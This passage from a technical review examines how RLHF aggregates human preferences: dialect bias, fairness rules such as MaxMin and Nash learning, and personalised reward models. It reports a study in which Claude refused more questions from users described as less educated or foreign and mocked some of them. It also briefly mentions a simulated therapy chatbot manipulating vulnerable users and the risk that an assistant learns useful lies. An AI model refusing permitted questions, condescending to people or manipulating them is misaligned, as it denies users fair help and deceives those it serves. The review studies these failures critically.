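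The translations may account for some of this. Speakers of the dialect had rated similar rule-based translations of social media posts as only moderately natural. All 17 models scored standard English answers higher than their translations, but 11 of them tended to score the dialect higher when people had written both texts in a pair. Those texts had no prompt, which may have affected the scores. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty, since every reward model it tested preferred different dialects on different topics. The average gap for one Llama model changed from +0.41 to −0.19 after instruction tuning. The feedback stage evidently treats dialects inconsistently, but these studies don't show that raters' prejudice is the reason.

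*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of covert prejudice on newer models. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, and all three gave the standard English tweets better ratings on most traits. The differences were mostly small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and larger when it was given both together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

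Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse in these side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, but that work asked models about African Americans as a group, while the later study labelled the dialect of each tweet. A model may have learned to describe the group favourably without learning to treat its dialect fairly.

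They also fine-tuned Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. This narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. They tested only finished models, so their study shows that the prejudice has persisted but not how preference training now affects it.

### Users described as less educated or foreign

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B the same multiple-choice questions but varied the short biography of the user that came before each one. The control condition had no biography. One set of 1,000 questions covered science, and another of 817 covered common misconceptions.

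Claude had the widest gaps. In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies and very similar wording.

| User described to Claude Opus | Science questions correct | Misconception questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.1% |
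| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.2% |

Being Iranian made a large difference to accuracy for a less educated user but almost none for an educated user. Auditing education and nationality separately would have understated the problem.

Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It declined to tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" without a description. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

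GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, though it did worse for less educated users in some of the others. Llama was less accurate on the science questions with any biography than with none, even when the biography described an educated American, but it was often more accurate on the misconception questions. The effect varies so much between models that it is probably not an inevitable result of preference training.

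The study tested only finished models, so it doesn't isolate preference training as the cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with less expertise reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. Both ideas are plausible, but biased pretraining data could also explain the results.

Some of Claude's replies suggest another explanation. Asked about inflation, it replied in broken English that people in "my village" did not worry about such matters. It seems to have imitated the user instead of answering, which is a failure to follow the task format. The biographies made this more likely, since many were caricatures that a language model had written, with phrases such as "book learning not my strong". The researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect.

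The results still matter for assistants that remember their users, because such an assistant brings a description of the user into every conversation. It may use that description to give some people worse answers, as the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation used information about its users to manipulate vulnerable ones. But an audit of current assistants would need real users' profiles and current models, tested before and after preference training.

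### Rankings for individual people

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models separately for each of 115 users. They then measured how well each user's ranking agreed with the overall one, counting only models that the user had judged.

They made the rankings in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at the same rating and adjusts the ratings after each vote. The other method fits a Bradley–Terry model to all of a person's votes at once. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1, so the overall ranking would have been almost useless for predicting which model they preferred.

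Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to personal taste. But both figures come from the same votes, and chance is a simpler explanation. These users submitted 59 different queries on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. Someone who truly prefers a model 60% of the time has a 46% chance of choosing it in at most three of six comparisons. With so few votes, chance affects Bradley–Terry more than Elo, because Bradley–Terry can give an extremely high score to a model that has won its only comparison, while Elo limits how far one vote can move a rating.

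The researchers show that another sample of such users would have similar average correlations, but not whether those correlations reflect personal taste or chance. To find out, they could simulate 115 people who all share the overall preferences and cast as many votes as the real users did. If the simulated correlations were also near 0.43 and 0.04, the real ones would be no evidence of personal taste.

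There is some evidence that users really differ. A model that used the topics and style of a person's queries predicted their Elo ratings with 35% less error than guessing the average, and their Bradley–Terry scores with 12% less. But the researchers tested the model on 18 users and chose its design by its performance on the same 18, which probably overstates the improvement. A user's topics may also matter because some models are better at code or fiction, rather than because people want different things from the same request.

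The 115 people are under 1% of the 13,383 users in the 2023 dataset. Gârbacea and colleagues included only people with at least 25 votes and analysed only English queries. People who vote that often on a website for comparing chatbots may be unusually interested in chatbots, so the result may not hold for people who just want a letter written.

The rankings also compare models from different developers, which differ in pretraining, size and much else, so they can't show whether a rater pool, averaging or anything else in preference training serves an individual badly. A better test would have each person compare answers from a single model before and after preference training, without knowing which was which. All 59 votes would then compare the same two versions, and if a person had no preference between them, chance would rarely move their result more than 13 percentage points from an even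 split.

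## Replacing the average with another rule

A single assistant that serves everybody needs a rule for settling conflicts between users' preferences. Standard training uses something close to a Borda count, but researchers have proposed several alternatives. The table applies them to the college-grant example, with no KL penalty.

| Rule | Answers that mention the grant | Utility, higher-income students | Utility, lower-income students | Average utility |
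|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Nash learning | 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| MaxMin | 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Min-max regret | 91% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Highest average utility | 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 |

The last three rows assume that the developer knows how much each group values each answer, which pooled comparisons don't reveal.

### Helping the worst-off group

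According to the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this principle to groups of raters. Their method looks for the policy with the highest value of

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is a reward model for group u. The procedure is as follows:

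1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by its own raters, and repeat step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Calculate the average reward that the assistant's current answers earn from each group's model.
5. Update the assistant to raise the lowest of these averages, then repeat step 4.

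The developer needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them, but doesn't need to know anyone's age or nationality. Suppose one reward model predicts that its raters choose the shorter answer 80% of the time, and another predicts 30%. A single choice of the shorter answer is only 2.7 times as likely under the first model as under the second, but nine such choices in ten comparisons are almost 2,000 times as likely.

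MaxMin protects a small group from being outvoted, but it gives no weight to gains for groups that aren't the worst off. In the grant example, it stops at 55% because both groups then get 0.55. Mentioning the grant more often would help the lower-income students far more than it would hurt the higher-income students, but it would make the higher-income students the worst-off group.

Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores would leave that group's predicted choices unchanged but could stop it from ever counting as the worst off. The developer therefore has to assume a common scale for comparing scores across groups.

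*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) avoids part of this problem by minimising the largest *regret* of any group. A group's regret is how much reward it loses compared with the policy that would suit it best, so any constant added to its scores cancels out. The method estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, trains one policy per type, and then trains a single policy that keeps the largest regret small. In the grant example, this rule mentions the grant 91% of the time, because the lower-income students have much more to lose. The rule still assumes that a point of reward means the same in every group.

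Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin on Tulu2-7B, a small language model, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

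They then compared the trained assistants with the original model. In one test, the MaxMin assistant won 57.5% of the time by one group's standard and 60% by the other's. An assistant trained on a single reward with a ten-to-one split between the groups won 55% and 45%. But the MaxMin reward models appear to have learned from groups of equal size, so a fairer comparison is with the assistant whose single reward was trained on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. GPT-4 judged these contests on only 50 prompts, so the eight-point difference for the second group is about four prompts.

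The method is also expensive. *MPO* (2025) notes that it requires several reward models and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so it may have very little data on the people it is supposed to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address this by assuming that groups have some tastes in common. A minority might want more explanation than the majority does, but both want correct answers. The reward for group u is

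r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

Here φ is the answer's embedding, B converts it into a few traits, and w_u contains the group's weight for each trait. B is learned from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights are specific to the group. If the embedding has 768 numbers and there are two traits, the minority's records have to determine two weights instead of 768. Training then maximises the lowest group reward, as in MaxMin.

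Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on three tasks: film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. In the review task, models continued reviews for two simulated groups. The majority wanted short text, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and somewhat about length. In the maths task, both simulated groups cared somewhat about correctness, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score on the review and maths tasks.

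| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task it did worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared traits only restricted the fit. Both methods did much worse than training on the true rewards.

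Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This seems too optimistic for very small groups. A developer with only one comparison from a group can't learn how that group weighs the traits, however much data other people provide. The method also assumes that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, or has inferred it by clustering. The main results give only the minority's scores, so they don't show how much the majority's scores fell.

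### What simulated raters can show

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, used simulated raters to isolate the effect of pooling. They programmed 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20–35 words, another detailed answers of 60–90 words, and the third technical answers of 40–60 words. The raters were 80–85% consistent with their group's preference and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

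The researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons, then sorted the raters into three clusters by their choices and fitted a separate model to each. The single model predicted 46.9% of choices by new raters, and the separate models predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that the majority's preferences dominate pooled training, but the group they call the majority was the same size as the other two, so the experiment can't show that larger groups dominate. It does show that a single model predicts badly when preferences conflict. The smaller gap is weak evidence of greater fairness. With about 80 test comparisons per group, chance could easily move each group's figure by ten points. Gopinadh and colleagues also didn't train an assistant, and having three reward models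 doesn't settle which one a single assistant should follow.

In a simulation, researchers know exactly what each rater wants, so they can check whether a minority got it. They can also shrink a group from 20% of the data to 1% without changing anything else, which is how Mukherjee and colleagues exposed MaxMin's weakness. But simulated groups are programmed, while real people may agree about tone and disagree about length, or differ by degrees without forming groups. In Community Alignment, knowing whether a rater preferred paragraphs or lists improved predictions by at most about 1%, whereas separate models improved them by 21 points in the simulation.

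### Winning every head-to-head vote

Nash learning from human feedback needs no information about who made each comparison. It also doesn't score answers individually. Scores always put answers in a single order, but majority votes may not, even if each rater ranks the answers consistently. Suppose raters rank a warm answer, a blunt answer and a rehearsal plan for the panicking speaker as follows.

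| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Warm | Blunt | Plan |
| 35% | Blunt | Plan | Warm |
| 25% | Plan | Warm | Blunt |

Among raters, 65% prefer the warm answer to the blunt one, 75% prefer the blunt one to the plan, and 60% prefer the plan to the warm answer. Whichever answer the assistant gives, most people would prefer one of the other two. The blunt answer has the highest Borda score, so standard training would favour it, although 65% of raters prefer the warm answer to it.

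Nash learning starts with a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would choose each. The assistant then competes against versions of itself, and training makes the answers that win more probable. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the goal is the policy π with the best result against its toughest rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

P is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. In practice, developers add a KL penalty for both policies.

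In the example, the solution is to give the warm answer 50% of the time, the plan 30% and the blunt answer 20%. No rival can then win more than half the votes. Voting theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*.

If one answer beats every other, Nash learning always gives that answer. This suits the majority but doesn't help a minority with stronger needs. In the grant example, where the vote is 80–20, the answer never mentions the grant. Nash learning's strong worst-case guarantee for average utility doesn't prevent this outcome.

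Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are. When the policy does mix answers, it picks among them at random, so someone who wanted the blunt answer is no more likely to receive it than anyone else.

### Asking each rater a little more

MaxMin and similar rules require information about how preferences vary between people, which can't be learned if each person compares only one pair of answers. Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, just as it would if every rater were indifferent between the answers.

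A choice among three answers, one warm, one neutral and one blunt, can distinguish these cases. Suppose half the raters value the answers at 2, 0 and −2 respectively, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Each rater chooses an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

| Population | Any two answers | Warm | Neutral | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
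| Indifferent | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The neutral answer is nobody's favourite, so the divided population rarely picks it. Chidambaram and colleagues build on an earlier econometrics result, which shows that asking each person to pick one of three answers once can reveal the full distribution of tastes. The result requires unlimited raters, sufficiently varied answers, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly finds that pairwise choices can't show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, and uses best-of-three choices instead.

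A second comparison from the same person also helps. Suppose half the raters choose warmth 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. If each rater judges two similar pairs, 82% will choose the same style both times, compared with 50% of indifferent raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses repeated questions in this way to measure lasting disagreement. It also lets raters abstain, which shows how many have no preference. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data.

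*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a developer must ask each person to meet different goals. One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to measure inequality. Two comparisons per person, or one question that people answer only if their preference is strong, reveal the whole distribution of utilities. A developer could then penalise answers that leave people with very unequal utilities.

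Earlier proofs showed that pooled comparisons can't reveal average utility, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also supports this conclusion. Ge and colleagues reach a different result because they assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall and that the developer can find a pair of answers to test any difference in taste. If some people care much more than others, pooled comparisons again can't reveal the average.

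Some developers already collect more information about raters' preferences than they use. OpenAI, for example, split the rankings by InstructGPT's raters into pairs for training. Keeping each ranking whole, with an anonymous code for the rater, would take little extra work.

### Why raters may misreport

All of these methods assume that raters report what they want, but a rater who understands the rule can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the warm answer to the blunt one, the other 45 prefer the blunt one, and all 100 rank the comic poem last.

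| Answer | Borda score, honest choices | Borda score, if the 45 lie |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| Blunt | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Poem | 0 | 0.225 |

The warm answer wins if everyone is honest. But the 45 can lie by choosing the poem over the warm answer, which lowers the warm answer's score without changing the blunt answer's. If at least 11 of them do this, the blunt answer wins. If all 45 do it and the other 55 retaliate by choosing the poem over the blunt answer, the warm answer wins again, but the poem comes second even though nobody likes it.

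This lie would fail under Nash learning, because the warm answer would still beat each rival by 55 votes to 45. A different lie works under MaxMin. In the grant example, suppose the higher-income students pretend that an answer with the grant is worth 0 to them instead of 0.5. MaxMin then mentions the grant 37.5% of the time instead of 55%. The higher-income students' true utility rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.56, while that of the lower-income students falls from 0.55 to 0.375.

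Switching to another voting rule can't entirely remove the incentive to misreport preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a rule picks a single winner and at least three answers could win, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting unless one person decides everything.

Hired raters probably have little reason to misreport their preferences to sway the result, since they may never use the assistant and the developer checks their work. Users who rate their own assistant have more reason, especially if they belong to an organised group that wants to change how the assistant treats a political subject. To succeed, they would need some idea of how other people vote and which answers they will be shown.

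### Written principles with public input

A developer can replace aggregated choices between answers with a document that says how the assistant should behave, and train the assistant to follow it. Anthropic does this with its constitution and OpenAI with its Model Spec.

A written principle can protect people whom a vote would overlook. A higher-income student comparing two answers will probably choose the one that doesn't mention the grant, but might still support a principle that the assistant should mention financial help to people who could need it. Critics can also read a principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with a reward model's parameters.

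Both companies have asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The team looked for statements that different groups of voters supported, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles.

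For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec. OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't.

These projects still aggregate preferences, though some of those preferences are now about principles. The companies also keep considerable discretion. Anthropic's team chose how to combine the public's statements, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept. Public input can expose a principle that many people reject, but it doesn't bind the company unless the company agrees in advance to follow the result.

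### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics object to using preferences at all, however a developer combines them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that people can't always rank those values on one scale. They propose that an assistant should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. We judge a doctor or teacher partly by the standards of the profession, not only by whether people liked the advice.

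Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preference matching, but they don't think negotiation is enough. They argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty from AI, but in the moment often reward answers that agree with them. They add that some widely held values are harmful even when people hold them sincerely, citing an estimate that 30% of adults worldwide believe children need physical punishment. People with such values could negotiate an agreement that endorses those values.

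They propose a minimum standard that no vote can override. The assistant should be competent, meaning that it helps users achieve their goals, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. For example, developers should judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds rather than by whether the user liked the plan. Honesty has to be a fixed limit because an assistant trained only on outcomes might learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that a patient keeps taking it.

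One objection is that whoever writes the standard has values of their own. Kazeev and Phan accept that their standard comes from a particular tradition. They answer that each part of it has an external test, such as whether a statement is true, whereas the only test of a preference is what people prefer. This answer is convincing for factual accuracy but weaker for competence, because someone has to decide which outcome counts. They acknowledge that advice about education could aim at higher earnings, independence or civic cohesion. They would let the user's goal decide, and treat the choice as a legitimate difference in values when the goal is disputed.

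The standard would still settle some conflicts that voting handles badly. If a student's goal is to afford college, a competent answer mentions a grant the student could receive, whatever most other students would prefer. But the warm and blunt answers to the panicking speaker can both be accurate, honest and useful. Kazeev and Phan leave such differences to adaptation, so a developer who offers everyone the same assistant would need another rule for choosing between those answers.

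## Learning a separate reward for each user

A single assistant that treats all users alike has to choose between the warm and the blunt answer for everyone. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out that when users split 51–49, always following the majority disappoints 49% of them every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints each user about half the time. An assistant that knew what each user preferred before answering could satisfy both groups.

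A *personalised reward model* takes the user's identity, history or description as an extra input, so the same answer can score well for one person and badly for another. Training a complete reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than most people would ever make. Most methods therefore assume that people judge answers by the same features and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

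### Shared features and personal weights

The reward for user u is a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + w_u2 φ_2(x, y) + …

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of features of answer y to prompt x, and w_u is the list of weights that user u gives them. The features might be length, warmth and formality, but training usually finds them, and they need not match any ordinary word. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to one person at a time:

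P(u picks a over b) = σ(w_u · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)))

SharedRep uses a similar formula for groups, but then trains one assistant for all of them, so it has to compare rewards across groups. If each user gets their own answers, the assistant only has to rank answers for one person at a time, and rewards don't need to be comparable between users.

Suppose length is the only feature, and the two answers in every comparison differ by one unit of length. Half of users give length a weight of +1, and the other half give it a weight of −1.

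| Users | Weight on length | How often they choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half who like length | +1 | 73% |
| Half who dislike it | −1 | 27% |
| Everyone pooled | 0 | 50% |

The pooled choices are evenly split, so the best-fitting pooled reward ignores length, although every user cares about it.

A new user is equally likely to be of either type. People who like length choose the longer answer 73/27, or e ≈ 2.7, times as often as people who dislike it. Each choice of the longer answer therefore multiplies by e the odds that the user likes length, and each choice of the shorter one divides them by e, so the odds depend only on how many more times the user has chosen the longer answer than the shorter one.

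| Net choices of the longer answer | Odds that the user likes length | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

If the developer keeps asking until one kind of answer is three choices ahead, they need about six questions per user on average and put about 5% of users in the wrong group. Those users are worse off than with the pooled assistant, which would have given them the length they dislike half the time. With λ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, a reward gap of 1 makes the favoured answer 22,000 times as common as the other, so a misclassified user will almost always get the length they dislike.

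The developer can learn this taste faster by asking the user to compare answers that differ more in length. If the two answers differ by two units of length, each choice changes the odds by a factor of e², and two more choices in one direction than the other are enough for 98% confidence. The developer learns nothing about this taste from a pair of equally long answers.

Real users don't fall into two types, so developers usually estimate the weights directly. They hold the features fixed and find the weights that make the user's recorded choices most probable. This is logistic regression with one unknown weight for each feature. If a user always chooses the longer answer, a penalty on large weights keeps the estimates finite, as it does with a unanimous vote. The weights describe what the user chooses, so someone who keeps choosing flattering answers will get a positive weight on flattery.

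### User embeddings

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) personalises the assistant without a separate reward model. Its method, P-RLHF, learns an embedding for each rater and puts it in front of the prompt, like a few extra words. In one version, each embedding is the sum of a part common to all raters and a personal offset. In another, it is a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors, much like the weighted features above.

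P-RLHF trains the embeddings and the assistant together, using a version of direct preference optimisation with two terms. The first fits each choice using the rater's own embedding, and the second fits the same choice using only the common part of that embedding. The second term prepares the assistant for new users, who get the common part plus any description they have written about themselves. A new user who writes nothing gets roughly the pooled assistant, and their choices have no effect until the developer trains an embedding for them.

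In one test, Li and colleagues relabelled data from ten annotators of Reddit summaries so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, because under the Bradley–Terry model a user who always picks the shorter answer has an infinite preference for shortness, and the shortest answer is an empty one. But someone who prefers a 20-word summary to a 40-word one still wants a summary. The comparisons showed that the three preferred shorter summaries, and training extended that preference far beyond the range of summaries they had judged.

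The researchers also trained on PRISM and compared P-RLHF with ordinary direct preference optimisation given the same written profiles. The best version of P-RLHF won or tied in 66% of 76 comparisons, so the participants' choices probably contained information that their profiles lacked. However, the participants never saw the answers, which GPT-4o judged by playing the part of each participant.

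### Inferring a user's tastes from a few choices

*Variational preference learning* (VPL) can adapt to a new user without further training. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a network called an encoder, which reads a few of one person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a vector z that summarises their tastes. The reward model then takes z as an input along with the answer. Training maximises

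E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a standard distribution chosen in advance. The first term is higher when z predicts the person's choices well. The second keeps the encoder from drawing strong conclusions that the comparisons don't support. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z, and the reward model uses it immediately.

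Some values of z can produce much larger rewards than others, because comparisons don't determine the reward's scale. This makes it hard to train one policy for all values of z. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer over other answers in the data. This average is a Borda score for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

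To test VPL on language, the researchers simulated two users, one who chose the more helpful answer and one who chose the more honest answer. They removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so no pooled model could do much better than chance. A pooled reward model built on Llama 2 7B predicted 47% of the users' choices, and VPL predicted 76%. In another test, with four simulated users and the smaller GPT-2, the figures were 53% and 61%. The results show that the encoder can use a handful of answers to tell such users apart, but not how much this would help with ordinary requests, on which people often agree.

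VPL can also choose the questions expected to reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Reward features and factorised rewards

In spring 2025 three teams proposed nearly the same linear design, in which training finds features shared by all users and a new user needs only a set of weights on those features. Barreto and colleagues call them *reward features*. The other two versions are *LoRe* (2025) and PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

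Training finds the features from the raters' preferences, which can be pictured as a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. Each cell contains the log odds that the rater picks the first answer. If the formula is right, multiplying a small table of weights by a small table of features reproduces the whole table. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, which is where *LoRe* gets its name. In practice, most cells are empty, and the rest contain a single choice instead of the log odds.

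Shenfeld and colleagues first split the recorded choices into two smaller tables with singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table. They then adjust both tables to make the choices as probable as possible. Without the decomposition as a starting point, the results varied widely between runs. Many combinations of weights and features predict the same choices. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore also penalise large weights.

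Barreto and colleagues ran the largest test on unfamiliar users. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. The reward model did not have access to these properties and learned its own features from about 61,000 training comparisons. It then adapted to 500 new simulated users. After ten comparisons from each, it predicted about 70% of their choices on new answers, and about 30 comparisons gave most of the possible gain.

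They also tried a simpler method, refitting only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model for each new user. After ten comparisons, it did no better than the pooled model. The length example suggests why. A pooled model gains nothing from representing length if the people who like long responses and the people who dislike them cancel out, so the refitted last layer may have no length feature to use. The developer therefore has to keep raters separate while the model learns its features, rather than just adding personal weights afterwards.

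Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models of the time, predicted users' choices no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons. This may be partly because the users' tastes were artificial. Few people choose answers by the number of adverbs, for example, and a language model might do better with preferences like those described in its training data.

### How many raters, and how many comparisons from each

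Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a reward model's error on the training data can differ from its error on the whole population. For m raters with n comparisons each, the main term is proportional to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within measures how much the error varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and V_between measures how much its average varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the contribution of V_within. Suppose both are 1 and the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons. The expression is about 0.10 with 100 raters who make 100 comparisons each, and about 0.03 with 1,000 raters who make ten each.

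The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. But a developer can learn very little about a rater's weights from a single choice, and with one choice per person, there are no other choices by the same rater to link it to. In practice, a developer needs many raters and several comparisons from each. PReF also needs different raters to judge the same answers. This overlap is rare in public datasets, though Community Alignment has some.

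### The test on volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a few choices between answers can personalise an assistant for real people. They learned the features from 84 simulated users, each with two tastes, such as a preference for concise or informal answers. They showed each of 28 volunteers 30 prompts, with two answers to each prompt. Their method, PReF, used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of that answer adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know that the purpose of the questions had changed.

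The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. That is a clear gain from 15 questions, especially since the features came from simulated people. But the personalised answers were compared only with GPT-4o's default answers, and some of the changes might have pleased almost everyone. A comparison with answers adapted to another volunteer's weights would have shown how much each person's own weights mattered.

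To reduce the number of questions, PReF chooses the pair of answers whose features differ most in the direction where the user's weights are least certain. If the first few choices have shown that someone likes short answers, the next pair might differ in formality. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random. Using more than about six features improved results little.

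A developer doesn't have to retrain the assistant for each set of weights. The simplest alternative is to generate several answers and send the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 candidates, and the advantage over the pooled reward model grew with the number of candidates. Other methods adjust the probabilities as the assistant writes. Both approaches require more computation per answer, but the developer only has to store a few numbers per user.

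*LoRe* reports more accurate predictions for unseen users than its baselines, and says that the method remains effective as the number of users grows.

Results with real annotators can be much weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three were barely better than guessing, so this small study provides little evidence about whether the annotators' tastes differed.

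### Writing a rubric for each user

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hidden features with text. Its reward model uses some of a user's past choices and any stated preferences to generate a description of the person in the current situation. It then generates a rubric with a weight for each criterion and uses it to score the candidate answers. For the panicking speaker, the rubric might give most of the weight to brevity and a little to reassurance. The user could read the rubric and object to it, as with a written principle.

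The researchers trained the model in three stages. It first learned from example evaluations by another language model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for scoring the user's chosen answer higher and for writing criteria that matched the user's stated preferences. The last stage added progressively harder cases.

To reduce the effect of a bad guess, P-GenRM can write several rubrics for the same user and average the scores. It can also use rubrics from similar users. It groups users around 50 *prototypes*, or typical patterns of preference. It assigns a new user to the nearest prototype, then adds the average score from the most similar users' rubrics to the average from the new user's own.

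The table shows how often versions built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the answer a real user had chosen. The data come from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, filtered to favour users whose choices leave room for personalisation.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
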